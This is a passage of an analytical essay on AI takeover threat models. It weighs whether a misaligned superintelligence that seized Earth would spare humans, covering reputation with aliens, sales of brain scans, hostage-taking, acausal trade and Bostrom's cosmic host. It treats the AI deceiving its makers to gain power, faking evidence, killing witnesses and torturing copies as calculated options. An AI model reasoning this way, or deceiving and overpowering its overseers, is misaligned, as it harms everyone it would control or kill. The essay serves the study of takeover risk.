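Another suggestion is to make the AI care less about each extra galaxy than about the last, which could have a large effect on bargaining. Suppose an AI values its resources in proportion to their square root, so that it needs four times as many galaxies to be twice as satisfied. In the war with 60–40 odds, the paperclip AI would then prefer a guaranteed 33% of everything to fighting. If the thumbtack AI felt the same way, both would prefer to war any split that gave the paperclip AI between about 32% and 86%, compared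 with 54–64% before. They could then reach a deal despite much larger mistakes about who would win, and could give up more to make it hold.

But the paperclip AI would still lose about 5% of what it valued if it gave a tenth of everything to a rival that it could have prevented.

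## Ask whether aliens would learn how humans were treated, and whether they would care

Humans can't take part in a value handshake, so bargaining does little to protect them. The AI's concern for its reputation might protect them more. In the earlier example, the AI gives up about one ten-millionth of everything to guard humans, and a slightly better reception from aliens could make up for that loss. The expected gain from guarding humans is *p* × *o* × *d*, where *o* is the chance that aliens can tell how the AI treated humans and act on it, and *d* is how much the AI loses if aliens hold mistreatment of humans against it.

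proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) reports the view of Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, that alien AIs will judge whether Earth's AI is trustworthy by how it behaved in earlier dealings. He imagines a large network of minds, far apart and strange to each other, that see cooperation as the best course once they meet. But game theorists had trouble explaining why a rational observer would pay attention to anyone's past conduct at all.

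### Why past conduct can matter

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) poses the problem using a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyzes a version with payoffs like these.

| | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
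|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

If everyone reasons backward from the last town, the chain can't scare off later competitors by fighting the first few. Suppose there are 20 towns. In the last one, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it shares, and the competitor enters because it knows this. The chain can't change what happens in the last town, so it has no reason to fight in the 19th either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain why people behave differently.

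Like these competitors, an alien that knew exactly what the paperclip AI wanted would work out what the AI could gain at their shared border and ignore everything the AI had done before.

Kreps and Wilson add a small doubt about whether the chain is ordinary. If competitors think there is a 10% chance that it enjoys price wars, then with the payoffs above, those in the first 17 towns all stay out. Even an ordinary chain would fight any early entrant, because sharing a market once would show that it was ordinary, and the remaining competitors would then enter. If the chance is only one in a million, the last 19 towns are still the only ones at risk, so a chain with a thousand towns would be safe in 981.

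In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) get a similar result by letting competitors doubt everything they believe about the chain, including whether it fights out of habit. In one example, a competitor that stays out earns at least three-quarters of what it would make by sharing the market. If competitors think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain fights out of habit, at most four of them will enter against a chain that always fights, however many towns it has. If they think the chance is one in a billion, at most 14 will enter.

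Reputations can be expected to develop when people are unsure of each other's options or motives and either deal with each other repeatedly in related circumstances or can see each other's past dealings. A reputation is worth more if its owner can use it often and soon. The AI would use its reputation with perhaps a dozen neighbors, and might not meet the first for 200 million years.

The AI's treatment of humans matters only if evidence of it reaches aliens that the AI later meets, and they think it predicts how the AI will treat them. The chain-store models don't settle what they would think. The reputation in those models is for toughness, and Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could get any result by cleverly choosing what the players are initially unsure about. If aliens suspect that some AIs are merciful by nature, and that merciful AIs make better neighbors, an indifferent AI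 has a reason to imitate them. It might instead imitate ruthless AIs if aliens suspect that some AIs are ruthless by nature and best left alone.

### The argument for sparing humans as a signal

The case for sparing humans starts from the AI's uncertainty about whether aliens exist, where they are, how they reason and what they disapprove of. Some aliens might be AIs that still serve the species that built them, and these AIs might punish one that had killed its own makers. Others might feel no sympathy for humans but take the killing as a sign that Earth's AI is a ruthless maximizer that can't be trusted to keep a long-term agreement. They could treat it as a threat, or leave it out of alliances and deals to share resources.

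If the AI spares humans now, it can still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. Sparing them would also take very little of its eventual resources. So the AI might keep them alive even if it thinks aliens probably don't exist, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. If AIs elsewhere reason the same way, sparing one's makers could become normal, and an AI that had killed its makers would stand out. Such a norm might apply more widely if there is what *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* calls a cosmic host, a set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. A norm of that kind wouldn't depend on the AI meeting aliens.

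The argument is strongest as a reason to wait. An AI that guards people for its first thousand years can meanwhile study how common life is and look for signs of aliens. It can kill the people later if it decides that no aliens will ever ask about them. Scanning people's brains before killing them would also preserve some of its options, since it could later bring them back, but aliens might still object to the killing.

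The wait might be too short to help anyone permanently. It's also unclear from the argument how well the AI would treat people. A population kept in shelters without computers might be enough to show aliens, and some people would think such a life worse than not living at all.

### A cheap signal

If any AI can spare its makers without giving up much, aliens may learn very little from finding them alive. Suppose aliens think 20% of AIs are reliable, meaning they keep deals even when they could gain by cheating, and the rest are opportunists. How much the aliens learn depends on how often each kind spares its makers.

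| Share that spare their makers | Chance the AI is reliable if its makers are alive | Chance the AI is reliable if they are dead |
|---|---|---|
| All reliable AIs, 10% of opportunists | 71% | 0% |
| Half of reliable AIs, 10% of opportunists | 56% | 12% |
| 10% of both | 20% | 20% |
| All of both | 20% | No AI has done this, so aliens have to guess |

In the last row, the AI gains no credit by sparing humans, but it might still lose credit by killing them. The chain store is in the same position in the early towns. Both kinds of chain would fight there, so competitors learn nothing from a fight. But Kreps and Wilson have to assume that competitors would take sharing as proof of weakness, and they admit that the assumption is somewhat arbitrary. For the AI to lose credit, aliens would need a similar belief about AIs that kill their makers.

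The situation in the third row is just as stable. If nearly all AIs kill their makers, aliens who discover that Earth's AI did so learn only that it is typical, and an indifferent AI has no reason to act differently.

The AI could make its signal stronger by giving humans more, but an opportunist could copy that too. Suppose being trusted is worth 0.3% of the AI's territory, the size of the zone that two civilizations might fight over at their border. If the AI holds 30 million galaxies, that is 90,000. An opportunist sure of a meeting would give humans up to 90,000 galaxies if it needed to give that much to be trusted, so a smaller gift proves little. A larger gift might show that the AI cared about people, but an indifferent AI wouldn't make it.

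### What aliens could find out

Aliens might see some of what happened for themselves. The AI's ships can't catch up with light that left Earth before the takeover, so aliens with good enough instruments could be sure that Earth had life. At a distance of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, a telescope would have to be about 30,000 kilometers wide just to separate Earth from the sun. It would collect a few million photons of Earth's reflected light per year and would have to remove the glare of a sun ten billion times brighter. A civilization that had rebuilt whole galaxies could probably manage this.

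The aliens would also have to be looking at the right time. The AI would take over Earth before sending out its ships, so the light showing what it did there would pass the aliens before any sign of its expansion reached them. They would miss that light unless they were already recording that part of the sky. They also couldn't see people in underground shelters, and if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, they might not see Earth at all.

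*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans send out evidence of their own. The message would warn aliens not to run any code that arrives from Earth and ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well. In return, humans would do the same for any AI the aliens built. The post suggests aiming at stars in the Andromeda galaxy, partly because the AI would have to wait about 5 million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there. One reader objected that the signal would take far too much energy. Another thought that older civilizations with hidden probes would already know what was happening on Earth. Aliens who did receive the message would learn from it only what humans wanted before the takeover.

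Everything else the aliens learned would probably come from the AI, which would have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare its story. It could kill everyone, keep their scans and genetic data, and grow a new population a century before the meeting. These people might sincerely believe their ancestors had always lived well. If faking is that easy, aliens have no reason to trust what they see, so an AI that had really spared humans would get no more credit than one that had faked it.

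An AI that had spared humans could invite observers early, leave durable records, or broadcast a continuous record of human life from its first year. Nobody can change a broadcast after sending it, but an AI that had killed everyone could broadcast a fabricated one from the start.

Reputations can fail even if aliens' evidence is almost perfect. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the tough chain simply enjoys fighting. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) instead has the tough chain commit in advance to a plan for all the towns, and competitors see a report of the plan that is occasionally wrong. Competitors then enter every town, and the chain never fights, just as in Selten's original argument. They believe they already know which plan a tough chain would choose, so they dismiss any report of a different plan as an error, and the chain gains nothing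 by committing to expensive fights.

Aliens might do the same. If they were convinced that sensible AIs spare their makers, they might dismiss a faint sign of killing as a misreading, and the AI could then kill without losing their trust. But Adolph and Wolfstetter's result depends on the tough chain choosing its plan by calculation. If some AIs spare their makers out of fondness, aliens have a real difference to detect, and slightly unreliable evidence is still useful. Adolph and Wolfstetter also left out chains that choose their plans at random, and they note that reputation might survive if such chains were included.

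### Looking at the AI's mind instead

If aliens could read the AI's mind, they could see whether it would keep a deal with them, and they would learn almost nothing more from how it had treated humans.

Supporters of the signalling argument reply that letting an alien inspect the AI's mind would be dangerous. The alien might learn the AI's abilities, goals and weak points, might be more advanced than it admits, and might offer a fake mind for inspection in return. The AI could show the alien living humans without exposing its own mind.

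The reply has some force at first contact, when neither side knows how strong the other is. But an AI that could forge its own mind well enough to fool an equal could surely forge a planet of happy people, so an alien that worries about a forged mind should worry more about a forged planet. The two sides might also find safer ways to build trust, such as building a successor together.

The AI's treatment of humans is useful as evidence to aliens only if they can check what happened on Earth but can't check the AI's mind. They could check what happened if they had watched the takeover themselves or heard about it from a source they trusted, such as a quiet civilization that had been watching Earth.

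### Three kinds of record

Suppose the aliens do know what happened. What they would conclude depends on what the AI actually did.

| What the AI did | Example | What it suggests to an alien |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a promise | It offered people a protected Earth if they gave up their weapons, then killed them | It may break a deal once it can gain by doing so |
| Killed the powerless | It promised nothing and took the biosphere apart | It gives nothing to those who can't pay or retaliate |
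| Stopped a competitor early | It took away the engineers' computers before the thumbtack AI could run | It acts against threats before they grow |

An alien considering a deal with the AI should worry most about any promises it broke to humans. The AI can avoid a record of broken promises by never promising people anything. But it may already have a record of deception, because a misaligned AI would probably have come to power by pretending to share its makers' goals. Sparing humans afterward wouldn't erase that record, and it would leave witnesses alive, which gives the AI a small reason to kill them or at least control what they say.

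Killing the powerless is weaker evidence of how the AI treats equals. An AI could exploit the helpless and still be reliable with its own kind, as the program PrudentBot is. Countries also cooperate despite objecting to each other's treatment of animals. Australia took Japan to court over whaling, and the two remained close partners. Aliens might likewise dislike what happened to humans and still sign a treaty with the AI.

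But an agreement between neighbors might have to last for billions of years, and the AI and the alien might not stay equals for that long. How the AI treated humans is evidence of how it acts when it is stronger, so that treatment matters most to aliens that fear falling behind. It could lead them to demand more protection or refuse to disarm. The evidence would matter less if commitments were binding, because the AI couldn't break the agreement after becoming stronger.

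Some aliens might also ask how humans had treated the AI. People often sympathize with fictional creatures that rise up against cruel makers, and aliens could feel the same about a takeover if humans had abused their AIs. The aliens would probably find it harder to excuse killing billions of people who had never built or used an AI.

### What the neighbors have done themselves

Aliens that the AI meets at a border are unlikely to condemn it for stopping the thumbtack AI, because every grabby civilization has itself prevented independent competitors across at least 100,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues allow that some might let new civilizations arise in their space, but those would start out surrounded by a much stronger power and so would not be independent competitors.

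A neighbor could do all this without killing anyone, by settling planets before anything on them could think. It might therefore see a difference between keeping engineers away from computers and killing eight billion people. Whether it objected to the killing would probably depend on its history. An alien AI that still served its makers might care a lot, while one that had killed its makers would have no reason to hold the same act against Earth's AI, unless it took the act as evidence of something else.

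The AI can roughly estimate how many of its neighbors would sympathize with humans. If building an AI that serves its makers is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, most alien AIs are misaligned too, and few would avenge humans. If it is easy, many neighbors might sympathize with humans, but a misaligned AI on Earth would have been unlikely. The AI's own misalignment is therefore some evidence that it will meet few sympathetic neighbors.

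Sympathetic aliens also have to be willing to act. If attacks between galaxies are as wasteful as Millidge thinks, few would go to war over people who died a billion years earlier. They could instead refuse to merge or trade, or bargain harder over the border. Any of these responses would protect people on Earth only if the AI expected it before deciding how to treat humans.

### When mercy looks reckless

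Some aliens might count the AI's gentle treatment of humans against it. If it had let humans go on building superintelligences, its alien neighbors couldn't be sure who would control Earth's region in a thousand years, or whether a new AI would honor the old one's agreements. They might prefer a neighbor that could guarantee its control of the region, and would then see preventing rivals as responsible.

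This is a reason not to let a rival arise, but it hardly counts against keeping humans alive. People in shelters without computers don't make the border less secure, although a very cautious alien might ask why the AI was taking any risk with them.

Killing humans would do little to make the AI look tough. The chain store frightens its competitors because it loses money by fighting, which shows that it will accept a loss to get its way. A superintelligence loses almost nothing by killing helpless people, so killing them shows almost nothing about its resolve. It would look tougher if it fought a rival that is still running, at great loss, instead of making a deal.

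Keeping up such a reputation could take a lot of resources. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a chain and a single competitor are each unsure how tough the other is, and the competitor can enter repeatedly. Both may keep fighting to protect their reputations, even though each will almost certainly lose money in the short run. Two civilizations that both wanted to look ruthless could waste resources along their border for the same reason.

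### A range for *o* and *d*

The chance *o* depends on whether aliens have good evidence of what happened, whether they lack a better way to judge the AI, and whether they would object to the killing strongly enough to act. The loss *d* depends on what the two civilizations could have gained by cooperating. At the low end, the civilizations would have stopped at a border anyway, and the aliens only insist on a somewhat larger part of the contested zone. At the high end, the aliens refuse a merger that would have given the AI about a tenth more of what it wants, roughly the gain from merging in the earlier example with iron and copper stars.

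The figures below are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens have good evidence of what happened | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| They have no better way to judge the AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| They object to the killing and act on it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *o* (the three multiplied) | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| *d* | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| *o* × *d* | 3 billionths | 9 millionths | A hundredth |

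If *p* is 0.5, guarding humans is worthwhile for the AI only if *o* × *d* is more than 2 ten-millionths. The middle estimate of *o* × *d* is 45 times that, but the low estimate is about a seventieth of it. Christiano's lower estimates of upkeep and of the chance that a rival slips through reduce the threshold to about 2 ten-billionths, which even the low estimate exceeds. These figures count only the gains from sparing humans, so the expected loss from aliens punishing the AI for sparing them must be subtracted. Such punishment seems unlikely if the humans are under guard, but nobody can be confident that a gain of only a few billionths is larger than that loss.

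The table leaves out aliens that are already watching. If hidden probes in the solar system saw the AI kill everyone, it couldn't fake a record of having treated them well, and the probes' owners might be able to destroy it before it spread. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that such watchers exist and would destroy the AI for killing humans but otherwise leave it alone. By killing humans, the AI would then lose on average a millionth of everything it could gain, ten times what it gives up by guarding them. It's unclear how much weight this deserves, because watchers might instead destroy any AI that expanded, however it had treated people. The AI could at least search the solar system for probes while it kept humans under guard.

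None of this gives the AI enough reason to let a rival arise. Aliens might care more about how it treated a near-equal than about how it treated humans, so *o* could be higher in that case. But even if every alien were certain to find out and care, and *d* were a tenth and *p* were 0.5, the AI would give up a tenth of everything to gain a twentieth.

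## Estimate what aliens would pay for humans

Aliens who don't care about the AI's reputation could still protect humans by offering to buy them. The AI could keep people, or scans of their brains, until it reached the border of a civilization that cared what happened to them, then trade them for territory or for paperclips that the aliens made for it. The average amount aliens would pay is *b*, which includes meetings with aliens who would pay nothing.

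### The sale Soares thinks possible

Soares concedes that an indifferent AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted the scans. He thinks there may well be friendly aliens who would buy the scans, revive the people and give them a small part of the aliens' territory. Humans might do the same if they built an AI that shared their values and it met one that had wiped out its makers. Soares imagines them offering a star for a saved copy of those makers. An AI that can predict such offers has a reason to save copies of the people it kills.

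Soares doesn't count this as survival. He thinks "the AI kills us all" is still a fair description of a future in which the AI stores everyone on disk and sells copies to aliens. Everyone would have died, and nearly all of what Earth's descendants could have done with their part of the universe would be lost. The rest would depend on the aliens' compassion and competence. Some buyers might give people the lives they would have chosen, but Soares expects others to want humans for alien reasons.

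Greenblatt disagrees with him partly about what counts as death. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would accept it after thinking it over, so by his definition someone whom kind aliens bought and woke up could have survived.

### How few buyers it would take

Redwood Research's notes on deaths after a takeover include payment by aliens among the reasons an AI might keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks humans need so little that a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough to save them, if each devoted a non-trivial share of its resources to it. He allows that nearly all powerful beings might have better uses for their resources.

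Suppose one civilization in a thousand would give a thousandth of its territory for humans. An AI with a dozen neighbors would then have about a 1% chance of bordering such a civilization. If the AI wants to maximize the average number of galaxies it gets, it would value that chance at about a hundred-thousandth of everything it has, which is a hundred times what it gives up by guarding people. If these buyers would give only a billionth of their territory, the chance would be worth a ten-thousandth of what the AI gives up by guarding people. The argument therefore depends much more on how much the buyers would give than on how rare they are.

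Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough. He also gives a 30% chance to a large motive, meaning the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive.

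These figures combine the AI's own caring with payment from anyone else, including parties it never meets. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt guessed that the split was 60% trade and 40% the AI's own caring. He later estimated a chance of about 35% that the AI would care enough on its own to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources. He estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would lead it to do so, provided that it cares about trade with parties it can't meet and that nobody pays more for a different outcome. He gave no separate figure for aliens at the border, so none of these numbers can be used for *b*.

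### How many aliens would care

An alien neighbor run by an AI indifferent to its own makers is unlikely to buy humans out of compassion. Soares has wildly guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks aligning AI is hard, but not so hard that most species would fail. Many are probably smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans are when they reach the same point, and a species with a hive mind wouldn't have to race against itself. He would have guessed lower if humans, the only such species we know of, didn't seem set on destroying themselves.

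*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a LessWrong essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more pessimistic. It argues that if aligning AI is hard in general, Earth's AI should assume that an alien AI may be misaligned too and may be able to hide it.

Suppose Earth's AI starts out thinking that alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that 90% of species succeed, or hard, so that 10% do. It would then expect half of its neighbors to be aligned. But it knows that it is misaligned itself, which is nine times as likely if alignment is hard, so it should expect only 18% of them to be aligned. The drop would be smaller if Soares is right that humans are unusually badly placed to solve alignment, because their failure would be weaker evidence about other species.

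An aligned alien AI does what its makers want, and they may not want to rescue humans. Soares guesses that most aliens wouldn't be happy to meet us. He expects many to be grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and a smaller fraction to be friendly. He also thinks conscious experience probably isn't common among advanced species, at odds of two or three to one, though he sees about a one-in-four chance that his reasoning contains a huge mistake. Aliens without conscious experience might see no reason to wake a stored human.

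### What buyers would want

| Buyer | What it wants | Whether scans are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer | The people who were alive at the takeover | Yes |
| Guardian | A human civilization that never stopped | No |
| Collector | An unaltered specimen | Yes |
| Scientist | Evidence of how intelligent life arises | Yes, and records might be too |

If the AI keeps a living population until it meets aliens in 200 million years, about 8 million generations will have passed, and the people at the end may not be recognizably human. A rescuer who cared about the AI's victims would place little value on their remote descendants. Some collectors might also prefer a copy of humanity stored at the time of the takeover to a population that had developed in a shelter for millions of years.

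A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the AI would do better to store people than to keep them alive, because stored people would appeal to the widest range of buyers, and competition between rescuers and "Weird Curious Zookeepers" could raise the price. The AI could rebuild the solar system if a buyer wanted it, and would lose only the few buyers who insisted on the uninterrupted original. The commenter doubted that trade had more than a 50% chance of saving people from something like death, and would have put the chance below 1% if not for uncertainty about the whole argument. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that most people found about as bad as death. He expected much of the effort to come from buyers who wanted to give humans what humans wanted, and thought some might pay the AI not to upload anyone by force.

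Scans are also much easier for the AI to keep. Greenblatt estimates that they might take about a trillionth of its resources. By guarding people, the AI gave up a ten-millionth, nearly all of it because of the risk of a rival, which scans remove. If each scan filled a million gigabytes and a gram of material held a hundred million gigabytes, which is less than DNA can hold, storing scans of all eight billion people would take 80 metric tons of material.

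Scientists are the only buyers in the table who needn't care about anyone, so even a misaligned alien AI might be one. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests that human evolution and culture could provide unique data that Earth's AI could use as currency. This fits Lane's view that distant civilizations would mainly want information from each other. But an alien would already know its own history, and each further example would probably teach it less. Earth's AI would also have had hundreds of millions of years to study humans, so it could sell its conclusions without handing over any people. And a scientist might not care how its subjects lived, so it could rerun human history with the wars and plagues included.

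### Whether a buyer could make its own humans

The AI couldn't charge much for humans if the aliens didn't mind which ones they got. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and fits in less than a gigabyte, and the aliens could grow humans from a few thousand genomes. If they only wanted creatures roughly like humans, the AI couldn't charge much either, because the aliens could design them without any data from Earth.

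The AI would have more bargaining power when selling particular people, because nobody can learn a person's memories from the light that leaves Earth. If the AI doesn't save those memories, nobody can reconstruct the person, and a rescuer can't buy them from anyone else.

If the chance of a meeting is 0.5, a buyer would have to give the AI about 2 ten-millionths of the buyer's territory to repay it for guarding people. That is six galaxies out of 30 million, or about 600 billion stars, any one of which could support as many people as Earth does. A buyer that only wanted as many happy people as possible would keep the stars and populate them itself. The payment would have to come from aliens who thought they owed something to the eight billion people on Earth in particular.

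The price might also be much lower than the most a buyer would pay. Once the scans exist, the AI loses almost nothing by handing them over, so the buyer can make a tiny offer and wait. The AI can refuse because nobody else has the scans, so the two might split the gain instead. But the first buyer could give copies to other aliens, and aliens who knew the humans were already safe would have less reason to pay for them.

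### Hostages

An AI that holds people whom aliens care about can threaten to hurt them. Redwood Research's notes list this as one of the few reasons an AI might deliberately harm humans, either for its own purposes or because someone else paid it to carry out the threat. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, but the results would probably be worse than death.

Suppose an alien civilization would give up one galaxy to free everyone whose scan the AI holds. It might give up ten to stop the AI from torturing them. The AI could then make a thousand copies of each person and demand more. Any civilization that met such demands would give every misaligned AI that learned of it a reason to take hostages.

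Aliens can avoid this if they commit to ignoring threats and to paying nothing for extra copies. Soares thinks sufficiently advanced agents would refuse to give in to threats, because giving in invites more threats. He was explaining why humans couldn't threaten a superintelligence into being generous, but aliens dealing with a superintelligence have the same reason to refuse. An indifferent AI gains nothing by hurting people if it is sure nobody will pay, so the danger comes from an AI that thinks some aliens might.

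An ordinary sale of people can look a lot like ransom if the seller killed them. Cautious aliens might refuse to buy from such an AI, or pay it less, in line with the rule proposed in *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 0.5 probability of meeting aliens, and loses a ten-millionth by guarding people and a trillionth by scanning them.

| Aliens' policy | Price for living people | Price for scans alone | What the AI does |
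|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any seller the same | 1 millionth | 1 millionth | Scans people, then kills them |
| Pay slightly more for living people | 1 millionth | 0.9 millionths | Scans people, then kills them |
| Pay only if the AI treated its creators well | 1 millionth | Nothing | Keeps people alive |
| Never buy | Nothing | Nothing | Kills people without scanning them |

Aliens could therefore rescue people and still give the AI no reason to keep them alive. The AI will guard living people only if they are worth at least 2 ten-millionths more than scans. A strict rule against buying scans gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, but if an AI kills everyone anyway, aliens who follow the rule have to leave the scans in storage.

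The strict rule also requires aliens to check how people have lived, and the AI could fake that evidence. Scans are easier to trust in one respect, because faking them would save the AI so little. But an AI that hadn't scanned anyone at the time might later invent eight billion life stories, and aliens would have little to compare them with.

### A rival would be a second seller

The prospect of a sale gives the AI a reason to keep people or their scans, but no reason to let people build a superintelligence. If humans built the thumbtack AI, it could make its own scans, and the two AIs would compete to sell the same people. Aliens could use that competition to push the price close to zero.

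Some guardians might pay more for humans who were free to build whatever they liked. The AI could keep people from having computers until the sale, and the buyer could then give them that freedom in its own territory and at its own risk. If the chance of a meeting is 0.5, aliens would have to pay a fifth of everything, or 6 million of 30 million galaxies, to make up for the rival's share. Soares doubts that all the other aliens combined would offer an AI half its territory for treating humans generously, and it's hard to see why they would offer a fifth for letting a competitor exist.

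### Putting a number on *b*

The estimate below assumes that the AI has a dozen neighbors, each with a territory as large as its own, and makes a single sale. The figures are guesses, though for the chance that a neighbor's AI is aligned, the high estimate uses Soares's two-thirds and the middle estimate uses roughly the 18% from the earlier example.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor's AI serves its makers | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
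| Those makers would pay for humans | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| At least one of twelve neighbors would buy | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Price | 1 trillionth | 1 billionth | 1 millionth |
| *b* | 6 quadrillionths | 2 ten-billionths | 9 ten-millionths |

For an AI with 30 million galaxies, these prices are 3 million stars, 3 billion stars and 30 galaxies. The single star in Soares's example would be far too little to repay even a trillionth. The table also assumes that each neighbor's success at alignment is independent of the others'. If alignment is hard for everyone, most of them will have failed, and the chance of finding even one buyer is lower.

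With *p* at 0.5, saving scans is worthwhile for the AI if *b* is above 2 trillionths. The middle estimate is about a hundred times that threshold, and the low one is far below it. Guarding living people is worthwhile only if *b* is above 2 ten-millionths. The high estimate is about four times that threshold, and the middle one is about a thousandth of it. If Christiano is right that people need much less upkeep and are much easier to guard, the middle estimate is just about high enough to make guarding them worthwhile, as long as the aliens won't accept scans instead.

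## Consider reasons that need no meeting

The savings on bargaining machinery, the value of a reputation and the sale of humans or their scans all depend on the AI meeting aliens. Some writers think an AI could have reasons to spare humans even if it never met any, because distant beings might model its choices and act on the results. Whether this matters to the AI depends partly on how it makes decisions.

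### Three ways to decide

Newcomb's problem is the usual test case for decision theories. An agent can take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

| Theory | What the agent asks | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | What will my action bring about? | Both boxes, because the money is already there or it isn't |
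| Evidential decision theory | What would I expect if I learned that I had acted this way? | The closed box, because agents who take it alone usually find $1 million |
| Functional decision theory | What would follow if my way of reasoning led to this choice, wherever someone uses or models it? | The closed box, because the predictor modeled the same reasoning |

An agent that follows evidential or functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

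The two theories differ when a choice and an outcome share a cause. Suppose a quirk in some chips makes AIs more merciful and also makes them last longer. An AI that follows evidential decision theory might see a reason to be merciful, because its mercy would be evidence that it will last longer. One that follows functional decision theory would ignore the link, since mercy doesn't make chips last. A defender of evidential decision theory could reply that the AI can inspect its chips first, and its choice would then give it no new evidence about its lifespan.

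Suppose the AI believes that alien AIs far beyond its reach are deciding what to do with their own creators. Under causal decision theory, it ignores their decisions, because nothing it does will affect them. Under evidential decision theory, it treats its own decision as evidence of theirs. Under functional decision theory, it acts as though it were deciding for every AI that reasons in the same way.

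This link doesn't protect humans if all the AIs are indifferent to their creators. If they all spare their creators, each gives up a little and gets nothing back, so they all do better if they all kill their creators. Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, makes a similar point about humans and their own AI. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the closed box whatever it expects the agent to do, an agent that follows functional decision theory takes both boxes. People who build an AI without being able to tell how it will behave are like this predictor, because their choice to build it doesn't depend on whether it will spare them.

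The link could matter to an AI that cares slightly about creators everywhere but wants resources only for itself. Suppose it would give up a trillionth of its territory to save one species, and its decision determines whether a million species survive. Saving them all would be worth a millionth of its territory, ten times what it gives up by guarding humans. If it also counts the resources that the other AIs give up, the gains and losses grow in proportion, so the link doesn't change its decision.

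### Trading with an AI it will never meet

Two AIs that want different things could gain from the link even if neither cares about its creators. The galaxy in the earlier example has 50 iron-rich and 50 copper-rich star systems. A paperclip AI with that galaxy to itself makes 150 paperclips, and a thumbtack AI with an identical galaxy, out of the first AI's reach, makes 150 thumbtacks. If each used its iron for paperclips and its copper for thumbtacks, they would make 200 of each in total.

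By cooperating, the paperclip AI gives up 50 paperclips at home, but it gains 100 in the other galaxy if the thumbtack AI also cooperates. The trade is worthwhile if the paperclip AI's choice raises the chance of the thumbtack AI cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. It must also care about paperclips it will never see and follow evidential or functional decision theory.

This gives the paperclip AI a reason to make some thumbtacks, but no reason to let a thumbtack AI arise on Earth, since it can make the thumbtacks itself. Humans gain only if some distant party wants them alive and can offer something in return.

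### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a larger version of this idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft from 2024. He thinks a host of powerful beings probably exists, because there are several ways it could. Someone might be running our world as a simulation. The universe might be infinite or large enough to contain many advanced civilizations. There might be other universes, or a god.

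A distant civilization could influence places it can't reach. Suppose it can predict how the paperclip AI treats humans, and makes paperclips in its own territory only if the AI treats humans well. If the AI cares about those paperclips and works out what the civilization is doing, it has a reason to treat humans well even though the AI and the civilization never exchange messages. An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore such a civilization, but might still want to please a simulator with direct control over its world.

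Bostrom distinguishes prudential from moral reasons to respect the host's norms. He expects superintelligences to act on the prudential reasons, but to act on the moral ones only if they already have moral motives. Some prudential reasons might also disappear as an AI learns more about its situation.

A critic on LessWrong set out in 2026 what the argument assumes:

1. Advanced minds share some form of rationality.
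2. Some of their civilizations can coordinate over vast distances, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of those preferences bind others, morally or as a matter of prudence.
5. A superintelligence can find out what they are.

If each step were 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. The critic doubts several of them. Some civilizations might hide, have no interest in anyone else, or shut down for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. If one civilization can impose its will on the rest at almost no loss, it will dominate them rather than share a norm with them. The critic also reports early tests in which different families of language models settled on different views about the host and tended to keep human interests at the center. Those tests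 are weak evidence about superintelligences, but they don't suggest that minds converge easily.

Even if all five steps hold, the norms might not protect humans. Bostrom expects the host to prefer cooperative newcomers, and thinks it probably cares more about a new AI's willingness to cooperate than about its particular goals. But he also considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs that happen to share a goal. Such a host might prefer that humans fail to align their AI, since the new AI would then share that goal.

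The argument therefore gives an AI only a weak reason to spare humans. Bostrom thinks the host may dislike quarrelsome newcomers, so the AI has some reason to settle with a rival that is already running, but no clear reason to let one arise. A host that disliked the paperclip AI might want humans to build a better one, but the paperclip AI could respond by becoming more cooperative itself.

### Matolcsi's simulations

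Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that in worlds where humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they use some of their resources to reward AIs that behave well in simulations.

1. The humans simulate many societies that are about to build superintelligence, well enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
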